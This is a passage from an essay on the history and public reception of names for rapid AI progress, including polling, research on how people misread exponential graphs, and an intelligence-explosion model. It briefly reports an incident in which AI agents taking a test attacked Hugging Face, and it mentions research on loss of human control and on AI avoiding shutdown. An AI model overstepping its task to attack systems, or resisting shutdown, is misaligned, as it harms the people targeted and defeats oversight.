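Later measurements don't show that progress stopped. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the field, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best model at about 126 when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and at about 142 in December 2024, just after the reports of a wall. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. The index rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by about 25 in the 21 months after. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, announced the result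 under the title *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Test scores aren't the same as reliable work, and companies spent far more on computing over this period, so the return on each dollar may well have fallen. Marcus has argued that some of the later gains came from networks using ordinary programs, which is close to what he recommended in 2022. He has a point about the methods, but this supports his advice more than his title, since systems built around deep learning kept improving for more than four years after he said it was hitting a wall.

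Altman's answer was therefore right about the obstacle, at least for the two years that followed. That doesn't mean the line on the graph will become vertical, or that anyone can predict further ahead.

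## How do lay audiences read these words and graphs?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives people the words "spike", "step function" and "wall" and asks them to draw what happens next. The direct evidence is Broderick's report that audiences usually asked whether his Spike would come down again, plus the reactions of a few members of the Extropians list. People who go to talks about the future of technology aren't typical of the public, and the list members had been arguing about the subject for years.

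Pollsters have asked the public about "singularity" and "superintelligence". Psychologists have tested how people extend steep curves, read charts and respond to metaphors, but nearly always on other topics.

### What people have heard of

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) asked 2,203 American adults in April how much they had seen, read or heard about "AI singularity". Twelve per cent said a lot, 29 per cent some, 27 per cent not much and 32 per cent nothing at all. "Artificial general intelligence" was better known, with 18 per cent saying a lot and 41 per cent some.

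These figures probably overstate how many people knew the word. The question defined the singularity as the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence, so anyone who had seen a film about such a machine could reasonably say yes. That definition is close to the event Vinge had in mind, but it leaves out runaway growth and prediction horizons. A person could have heard a lot about the singularity in this sense and have no opinion on the shape of any curve.

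Fewer people recognise a term when they have to supply the meaning themselves. YouGov found that only 34 per cent of Americans could correctly identify "LLM" as "large language model", the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and 48 per cent weren't sure. Specialists don't always know each other's terms either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Broderick was probably right that a technical name tells most people little.

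The polling firm Bryson Gillette in effect tested the idea of an intelligence explosion, without using the name, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 American adults and first described two kinds of AI to them, one as good as skilled human experts and one far better than the best humans. In describing the second kind, it mentioned that many researchers think the shift from the first to the second could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Few respondents thought this shift would happen quickly.

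In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, 49 per cent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for strict limits on such systems. The public's median forecasts for the two are therefore about three years apart, which is a soft takeoff in Vinge's terms.

These opinions are not very firm. In the same survey, 67 per cent believed that superhuman AI would be developed one way or another. Three weeks later, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported that 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If both samples represent the same public, at least 28 per cent of Americans would have agreed with both predictions. People without a settled view may accept whichever future the pollster describes.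 On a graph, the future in the YouGov question would be a curve that always stays below the human level.

Polling people about "superintelligence" became harder in September 2026, when President Trump decided to make the word the new name for AI in general. He told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already described hypothetical machines that outperform humans at a broad range of tasks.

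The public has been slow to adopt Trump's term "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reported in late November that people in all 50 states still searched Google more often for "artificial intelligence". But the new name could still make surveys harder to interpret. In a study covered by Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and a few of them may have been thinking of the chatbots they already use.

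### Extending a steep curve

Most of the names in this debate come from graphs, and psychologists have known for fifty years that people are bad at extending steep graphs. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a short series of numbers and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. In one version, an index of pollution went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and participants had to predict its value five years after that.

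Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last year's rise of 93 would say 613. Most people did nearly that badly, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither having exponential growth explained to them first nor having daily experience of growth processes helped people do better.

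In *Analyzing the Misperception of Exponential Growth in Graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 participants to continue a scatter of points. People continued straight lines accurately, but they continued exponential curves too low when the points were noisy, whether they pointed to a place on the graph or named a number. Their errors suggest that they sometimes mistook the exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but whose percentage growth keeps falling. Errors were smaller among people who knew more mathematics and among those who saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points.

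This applies fairly well to the Spike, since Broderick's readers have to do almost exactly the same task with his graph. His curve is smooth, which should help them. They would probably still expect less growth than the formula implies, so a dramatic name might partly make up for their underestimate.

But in both experiments the right answer was whatever the formula gave, and real growth often departs from the formula. Anyone who had intuitively underestimated Stine's speed curve in 1961, or von Foerster's population curve, would have made a better forecast than the people who did the calculation. The experiments show that people are poor at continuing exponentials, but not whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

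In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People who had expected a steep curve but underestimated it would say this, and so would people who had never thought about AI's pace. By October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). People can object to the rate of development without any idea of where the curve is going.

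*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists this bias among the reasons why warnings of human extinction from AI fail to move people. In its test of messages on 1,063 respondents, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. This result is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the messages differed in subject as well as in how much exponential growth a reader had to imagine.

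Instruction can improve people's estimates of exponential growth. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020. Participants saw the spread of the virus as roughly linear. Those told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. This differs from the 1975 result, perhaps because the subject was in the news every day and the instructions were more specific.

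The way growth is stated also affects how well people grasp it. A rise of 26 per cent a day is the same as a doubling every three days, and multiplies the total by about a thousand in a month. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that people underestimated growth less when they were told the doubling time. None of the names in this report gives a doubling time, so a speaker who wants an audience to grasp how fast something is growing would do better to add "doubling every two years" than to look for a more vivid name.

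### The same deaths on two charts

During the pandemic, newspapers printed the same figures on linear axes and on logarithmic ones like those of Stine's semi-log graph paper. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths. Half saw a linear scale and half a logarithmic one. When asked which of two weeks had seen more deaths, 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of the logarithmic group.

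Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Graphs with Logarithmic Axes Distort Lay Judgments*, also found that people shown logarithmic graphs made worse predictions and thought the disease was less dangerous. A short lesson in how to read the scale reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Yet Ciccione and colleagues found that people extrapolated exponential growth better on a logarithmic scale. The two results are probably compatible. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people are good at continuing straight lines but bad at working out how many deaths lie between two heights on an axis that goes 10, 100, 1,000. The logarithmic chart therefore suits someone who wants to extend growth at a steady rate, and the linear chart suits someone who wants to know how much was added last week.

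Lay readers could easily mistake the straight line on a semi-log plot of technological progress for slow, ordinary progress. On linear axes, which Broderick used, they would see the size of the recent rise at once. But only the semi-log plot would show, as a bend in the line, whether the growth rate has increased, so the graph that lay readers read more accurately also hides the evidence they would need to judge Broderick's claim.

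The effect on opinions is less certain. Sevi and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in Canada and reported the result in their title, *Logarithmic Versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*. But Canadians that spring had many other reasons to support or oppose a lockdown. An audience that first learns of the Singularity from a slide has little other information, so the choice of axes might matter more.

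### When a spike falls

In medicine, a spike is nearly always a rise followed by a fall. A nerve cell's spike is a jump in voltage that reverses within a few milliseconds. In recordings of brain waves, neurologists call a pointed peak a spike if it lasts between 20 and 70 milliseconds and a sharp wave if it lasts longer. Nurses expect a patient who "spikes a fever" to cool down again.

Everyday usage of "spike" is looser. Merriam-Webster lists one sense for a momentary rise *and fall* in electrical potential, and another for an abrupt increase in something such as prices, with no mention of what follows. Broderick's usage fits the second sense, while Finney objected to the first.

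For two years of the pandemic, the public saw newspapers use "spike", "surge" and "wave" for rising case numbers, which always fell again eventually. In the United States, reported cases averaged about 120,000 a day in mid-December 2021, about 800,000 in mid-January and fewer than 100,000 by the end of February. More's "surge" had come to describe the same rise and fall as "spike".

Zhang, Marioli and colleagues (2021), in *A Second Wave? What Do People Mean by COVID Waves?*, complained that even researchers and policymakers had no shared definition of a wave. They proposed one based on whether each infected person was passing the virus to more or fewer than one other, and used it to count upward and downward waves in 179 countries. Wicke and Bolognesi (2020), in *Framing COVID-19*, found that people used words from warfare more than those of storms, monsters or tsunamis in about 200,000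 tweets from March and April 2020. Neither study asked readers what they expected to come after a spike, so the idea that the pandemic strengthened the literal reading is plausible but untested.

The pandemic charts that showed a spike plotted daily cases, which are a rate. The running total of American cases rose from about 50 million to about 79 million over the same winter and could not fall, so its graph was a step. Someone who learned "spike" from the news and then sees the word applied to a graph of the *level* of technology will expect the level to fall afterward, though the pandemic charts give no reason to expect that.

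People confuse rates with levels even when the wording isn't misleading. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed participants a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute and asked when the most people were inside. The shop is fullest when people start leaving faster than they arrive. Fewer than half of a group of MIT graduate students answered correctly, and many picked the time when the crowd was growing fastest.

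This experiment is the most relevant to the question Broderick's audiences asked. To answer it, they had to see that progress can slow down while technology stays where it is, and many well-educated people can't solve the equivalent problem about a shop. Replacing "spike" with "step function" would remove one source of confusion, but people would probably still have this difficulty.

### Beasts, viruses and share prices

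All this assumes that a name can change what people expect. The best-known evidence is *Metaphors We Think With*, in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked people to read a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but the report called crime "a beast" for some readers and "a virus" for others. Roughly seven in ten of the "beast" readers wanted more police and tougher punishment, compared with a little over half of the "virus" readers, who were more likely to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it worked by shaping how people read the rest.

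If that result holds, it matters for Broderick, who used his metaphor as a book title. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to reproduce it in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's opinions beforehand. Readers moved towards stricter enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors still had an effect. The effect is probably real under some conditions, but small enough to disappear under others.

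*Metaphors and the Market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment comparing commentaries that described a share price as acting on purpose, as when it "climbs", with ones that described it as being moved by something else, as when it is "swept upward". Readers were more likely to expect the trend to continue when the price was described as acting on purpose. So a metaphor can change how people extend a line, at least for share prices over a short time. People might likewise expect more from technology that "takes off" than from technology that "spikes", but nobody has tested those words, and share prices, unlike technology, have no physical limit.

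Researchers have begun to test metaphors for AI itself. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on research involving 8,255 Americans that tested metaphors and other ways of talking. Its subject was AI's effect on society rather than the shape of a curve.

### The Rapture for nerds

Some listeners are reminded of the Rapture instead. Many evangelical Christians believe that near the end of the world God will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The SF Encyclopedia quotes the phrase after describing the Singularity's usual result as transcendence "stripped of mysticism". A 2012 anthology of Singularity fiction was titled *Digital Rapture*.

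In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Broderick called the Spike "a profoundly suspect suggestion" because people had heard this sort of thing before, in religious prophecies of the End Time. He regretted that the expected dates fell so close to those proposed by the superstitious. He also asked whether the idea was a cargo cult that relied on a god in the machine for salvation.

Broderick worried partly that sceptics might dismiss the forecast without examining it. Sandberg, whom he quoted, was more concerned about enthusiasts. He complained that the idea "fits in too well" with what people are already inclined to believe. If they come to see the Transcension as all-powerful and inevitable, they may feel helpless, and then they have no more reason to study the details than someone who thinks the idea is nonsense.

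Readers can hear religious meaning in a name even when nobody intends it. Before he settled on "super intelligence", Trump held an online vote on names for AI that included "supreme intelligence", and then withdrew that option. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reported that the word had angered some of his religious followers. Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?* reported Trump's own explanation, that "supreme" was losing badly because people connected it with the Supreme Court. Both explanations could be true. "Spike" and "step function" have no religious overtones, which is an advantage over talk of transcendence, though Broderick didn't list it among his reasons in 2002.

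The resemblance to prophecy doesn't refute the forecast. In 1945, physicists built a working weapon that could destroy a city with fire from the sky, much as in several passages of the Bible. Whether machines will soon design better machines depends on things like research effort and the time it takes to make a chip, not on what the prediction reminds people of. Forecasters can also be proved wrong in ways that a prophet can avoid. Clemmensen named a date in 2006 and was proved wrong when it passed.

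The resemblance to religion does give a reason to suspect the believers' motives. The novelist David Brin, who contributed to the same discussion as Broderick, placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes for salvation through technology that included eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter and the colonisation of space. He said he believed in it anyway because, with weapons of mass destruction spreading, "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a Singularity, but it has no bearing on whether one will happen. People who badly want a conclusion tend to check the arguments for it less carefully, so the religious comparison is a fair warning to enthusiasts even though it fails as an objection.

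Broderick asked for "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence. Research on how to talk about the dangers of AI suggests that citing a real event helps. Engagious (2026) tested messages on groups of Americans in August and found that talk of catastrophe became plausible to them only after they heard about actual harm. The example was the previous month's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test. Even then, respondents brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script may have prompted these references, since it included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction.

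## Why did "Singularity" outlast the other names?

In a March 2002 message to the Extropians list, Broderick defended "the Spike" but conceded that the term had made only a small impact, mostly in Australia, and that a coming book by Kurzweil would crush it "in one fat blow". He said he didn't mind, and that he could still feel satisfied about "virtual reality", another phrase he claimed as his own.

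He was right about the outcome. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005 and became a bestseller, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, credits it with helping to popularise the term. Vinge's word is still in the news two decades later. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk made the same claim on X after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

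### Kurzweil's version

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was popularising a different idea. By 2002 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had helped to found. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) reported two remarks by Kurzweil that had baffled him. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why machines that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

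Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's "Singularity" was just ordinary technological progress. On Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, and ten years later it buys a thousand times as much. That is about one doubling a year, with no adjustment for the superhuman engineers who have arrived in the meantime. Vinge and Yudkowsky considered the arrival of superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the Singularity.

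The complaint is slightly unfair, because Kurzweil did expect growth to be faster than exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Kurzweil favoured a curve on which the level is squared at regular intervals, such as from 10 to 100, 10,000 and then 100 million. The doubling time on such a curve keeps shrinking, but the level is finite at every date. Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". So the man who did most to spread the word "singularity" didn't expect one in the mathematical sense. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, though, because superhuman minds make no difference to this formula either.

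Yudkowsky also objected that Kurzweil left people nothing to do. Whenever Yudkowsky raised the idea of influencing the Singularity, he met "blank incomprehension". He still expected to benefit from Kurzweil's fame, because people who liked the "pseudo-Singularity" might search for "Singularity" online and end up at the Singularity Institute.

Later readers have disagreed about what Kurzweil meant by the Singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress, and contrasts it with a gradual version that Altman prefers. Yudkowsky couldn't find a break in Kurzweil's version. Kurzweil's book defines the Singularity as a future *period* of very rapid and deep change, which fits Altman's claim to be "in" it better than Vinge's wall does.

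### Templeton's search for a better word

Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext form, wanted to replace the word before Kurzweil's book came out. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, posted in September 2004, he argued that the word was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else.

Templeton wrote that the change Vinge described would be continuous, so nobody could identify the second it happened. He compared it to the origin of language, since nobody could say when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. He wanted a name that suggested a "blind corner", a sharp turn that you can't see around until you reach it, but admitted that a corner doesn't convey acceleration.

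Readers offered several replacements:

- "Technological phase change" came from a reader who didn't think progress could run off to infinity. Ice follows predictable rules until it melts, and then water follows new ones that nobody could have worked out from the ice.
- "Tipping point" came from epidemiology, where a small event can turn a contained infection into an epidemic. People usually identify the event only afterwards.
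- "The Emergence" arrived in 2006 from a reader who thought the original word was fine but felt he ought to contribute something.

Clemmensen had also used "phase change", for a transformation that happens almost at once. Templeton's reader meant a change that could spread slowly and unevenly, since part of the ice can stay frozen while the rest melts. The name therefore covered both a hard takeoff and something close to a soft one. But both men implied that the new state would last, since meltwater doesn't freeze again unless something cools it. "Tipping point" doesn't imply this, since an epidemic that passes one usually ends.

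Broderick also commented. He considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall", rejected both because they don't convey acceleration, and asked, "How about... the Spike?" Yudkowsky proposed "International Talk Like a Pirate Day".

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, was one of two readers who defended the existing word. He thought Templeton wanted a name for a slow Singularity, and that the Singularity might not be slow. After a hard takeoff, people might look back and identify "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". A change that fast would very nearly deserve the mathematical term. This defence is fair if takeoff is hard, but it makes the name depend on a forecast about speed, which Vinge had treated as a separate matter.

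The reader who suggested "the Emergence" replied more practically that "singularity" was already well established, and that as an Esperantist he knew how hard it was to change people's language. He thought it mattered little that the word meant nothing to most people, because they could learn its meaning and needed only a pronounceable label that nobody else was using. He also liked the sound of "The Singularity", with a capital letter and the definite article.

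Templeton tried again in 2008. In *Better word than "singularity"*, he wrote that Kurzweil had given the term a big boost against Templeton's advice, so people were now more attached to it. (He disclosed that his partner had contributed a good deal to Kurzweil's book.) He proposed "the Takeoff", which most people already knew and specialists already used in "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". He dismissed "the spike" as plain wrong except in dystopian visions, because a spike comes back down sharply. Finney had made the same objection six years earlier.

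One reader found "takeoff" too bland and suggested "paradigm shift". Templeton replied that marketers already used that phrase to mean "a minor new release of our product". He agreed that "takeoff" might be too weak and considered "the Upheave", but that name suggested vomit.

### The Singularity Institute sells its name

The Singularity Institute dropped the word from its name in 2013. In December 2012 it had sold the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, to Singularity University, a business education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after "much discussion and market research".

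Brand confusion was therefore the official reason, but some people at the institute already had doubts about the word. An earlier request for ideas, *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, described a friend in Britain who never said "singularity" when discussing the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought the version about accelerating change was "a bit mental". The post suggested that perhaps the term should go if it was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach. The proposed replacements included "The Center for AI Safety" and "A.I. Impacts Research", and other organisations later adopted nearly identical names.

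These doubts help explain why the institute was willing to sell its name, though they don't show that it would have renamed itself without the sale. *The Singularity Wars*, a blog post about the sale, reports that the university bought the whole "Singularity" brand and that its graduates had begun to say they were "at Singularity last week". The post concludes that it was time to stop using the word. In 2002 Yudkowsky had hoped that Kurzweil's readers would find the institute by searching for "Singularity", but in 2013 the institute gave up the name to the university, a company Kurzweil had co-founded.

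### Later objections

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam renewed the mathematical complaint in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. They disagreed about how likely superhuman AI was to arrive soon, but came fairly close to agreeing on the name. Naam argued that a machine twice as intelligent as a person couldn't make itself infinitely intelligent, and that people who didn't expect infinity should stop using a word for it. Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to something "pretty damned high in fairly short order".

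Vinge had also rejected the idea of infinity, so this part of Naam's case doesn't apply to him. Naam had better objections. He argued that people used the word for very different things, so they often didn't know what they were arguing about. He also thought it encouraged a kind of magical thinking, in which a coming Singularity would take care of disease, poverty and the climate. Dvorsky agreed to retire the word because it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know", although Vinge had wanted it to do exactly that.

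In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten also rejected a literal singularity. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this last claim was mistaken. The human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano agreed that growth rates couldn't rise forever, but thought that if they rose a great deal, most people would call it a singularity anyway. He may be right, in which case people will use the word for any sufficiently dramatic acceleration, despite the mathematical objection.

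### Why the word survived

Some of the reasons are documented. Vinge's term had been in print for 13 years when Broderick announced his, and by 2006 one of Templeton's readers was defending it as the established term. Templeton, Felten and Quiroz-Gutierrez all credit Kurzweil's book with spreading it further. An institute, a conference and a university also put the word in their names. The institute did so before Kurzweil's book came out, and the university later paid for exclusive use of the word.

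It is harder to say how much each of these mattered. Kurzweil presumably chose the word partly because it was already known, so his book and the head start aren't independent causes. Broderick said "the Spike" failed to catch on because few people outside Australia had come across it, but Tor had published his American edition the year before he wrote that. Wider distribution may have helped less than he thought.

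Other explanations are guesses. "Singularity" may have lasted because it is vague. Most people don't picture a curve when they hear it, so they don't ask whether the curve comes down again, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman can all use the word for different forecasts. But "the Emergence" is at least as vague and didn't catch on. It may also have helped that "Singularity" sounds grand. Naam disliked that and the Esperantist enjoyed it, but two opinions don't tell us much about the public.

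"Singularity" outlasted "spike", even though "spike" is shorter, plainer and easier to picture. This counts against Broderick's own theory of names.

### Takeoff

Few people who study AI adopted "the Takeoff", Templeton's capitalised name for the event, but researchers routinely argue about whether "takeoff" will be hard or soft, or fast or slow. The adjective indicates the speed, so the noun can stay neutral. "Singularity" never acquired a similarly convenient pair of adjectives.

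"Slow" can be misleading here, because even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. In 2018 Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

"Takeoff" describes the start of the change more than what follows. Templeton wanted it to suggest leaving the ground for "a whole new realm". Real aircraft climb, level off and land, so a literal-minded listener could object to this word much as Finney objected to "spike", though nobody in Templeton's comments did. People probably think of a takeoff as the start of a journey.

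### The gentle singularity

*The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's essay of June 2025, combines several of the older images. He opens by claiming that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He adds that the result so far is much less weird than it seems it should be, since people still die of disease and robots don't yet walk the streets.

In physics, the event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A traveller who fell into a big enough black hole would notice nothing unusual on crossing it, which suits Altman's point that a decisive change can feel ordinary. The rest of the comparison suits him less, because the traveller can't avoid the singularity at the centre and dies.

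Altman also describes progress as a single smooth exponential, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponentials do look that way, but they do so from every point on the curve, as with Broderick's graph, so the description can't explain why takeoff should have started in 2025. If something did start then, the curve must have bent, and it isn't a smooth exponential.

Sam Altman's title "The Gentle Singularity" describes how the change will feel, and critics treated it as an attempt to reassure. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* found that it made the effects of superintelligence sound big but manageable, "and even mundane". Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. A smooth curve and a calm start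 don't settle whether it will be, because even smooth exponential change can become too fast for people to adapt to.

At least one reporter also explained the metaphor without relying on physics. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) described the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. This is a claim about a process inside AI companies that somebody could check.

### Intelligence explosion

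Dvorsky preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion", and most recent technical work uses it too. The most prominent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define the explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they don't use the word "singularity".

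Their definition concerns the rate of progress. It requires neither infinity nor a prediction horizon, and it lets them estimate how fast the change might be. Their model assumes that AI systems do all the research and that better software means more or better researchers. Progress adds to this workforce but also uses up the easier ideas. The number r measures the balance between these two effects. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress gradually fades.

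Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The average of these implies that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

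If the series continues, the vertical asymptote comes back. Infinitely many doublings, each 76 per cent as long as the last, fit into about 19 months, only two months after the point where the calculation stops. Chan and colleagues write that the model breaks down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, and that r must eventually drop below 1. So they expect the acceleration to end, but don't know how far it would go first.

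It may never begin. For two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which may have caused some of the gains that the model attributes to research. The five-week figure is best read as what would happen if the central estimates were correct and nothing else interfered.

As an image, an explosion has a clearer ending than a takeoff, because a charge releases its energy very quickly and then runs out. The rate of release is a spike and the total energy released is a step, which matches the acceleration and limits that Chan and colleagues describe. Explosions also destroy things. Their paper discusses loss of human control at length, so the violent overtones aren't out of place, though they would be awkward for anyone who expects a mostly happy outcome.

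The idea of an intelligence explosion is sixty years old, but its recent popularity clearly comes from a change in researchers' views. Hinton wrote on X in October 2026 that many leading researchers had only lately come to believe one could happen soon, according to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial news site.

### Recursive self-improvement

The "RSI" in that Chinese headline stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The term describes a cause of progress and does not specify the curve that progress will follow. Yudkowsky was using it by 2001. Ord applies it very broadly, to cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does everything, and to loops whose gains grow explosively and loops whose gains soon die out.

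The shape of the curve depends heavily on how long each loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If every loop takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite however large the gains are. If the loops shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, even tiny gains can produce a vertical asymptote, provided they add up without limit. The delay in chip factories that ruins the speed explosion is one example of this rule.

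Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches a more plausible course in four phases. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work, and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. The plateau might lie far below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the best possible neural network is still a poor way to use a computer, or because nobody has the right training data.

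This account describes the aftermath in far more detail than the word "singularity" does, but people can't use it to work out which phase they are in. Ord points out that growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after is faster than exponential but need not lead to an asymptote. So a few years of rising growth rates can't show whether Altman is right that the singularity has arrived.

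### Pacing

By 2026 people had also begun to talk about controlling the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to "pace and constrain" automated AI research, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this a "speed limit" and proposes international agreements so that countries could slow down without fear of falling behind.

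A speed limit restricts how fast capabilities rise without capping their level. The resulting curve depends on how the limit is stated, so a government that wanted to prevent an explosion would have to choose its units carefully. If capabilities may rise by only a fixed number of units a year, an explosion flattens into a straight line, like the one Heinlein thought only very daring people would predict. If they may rise by only a fixed percentage, it becomes an exponential. If regulators measure capability on a logarithmic scale, like that of chess ratings, a limit of a fixed number of points a year also permits exponential growth in the underlying capability.

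"Pacing" differs from all the earlier names because it describes something people do to the curve. Broderick, Finney and More disagreed about the shape of the future, but they mostly treated it as something to forecast. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that Kurzweil treated the curve as inevitable and saw any role for human action as a weakness in his argument. People who talk of pacing assume that human action can change the curve, though nobody has yet shown that competing companies and countries would keep to a limit.
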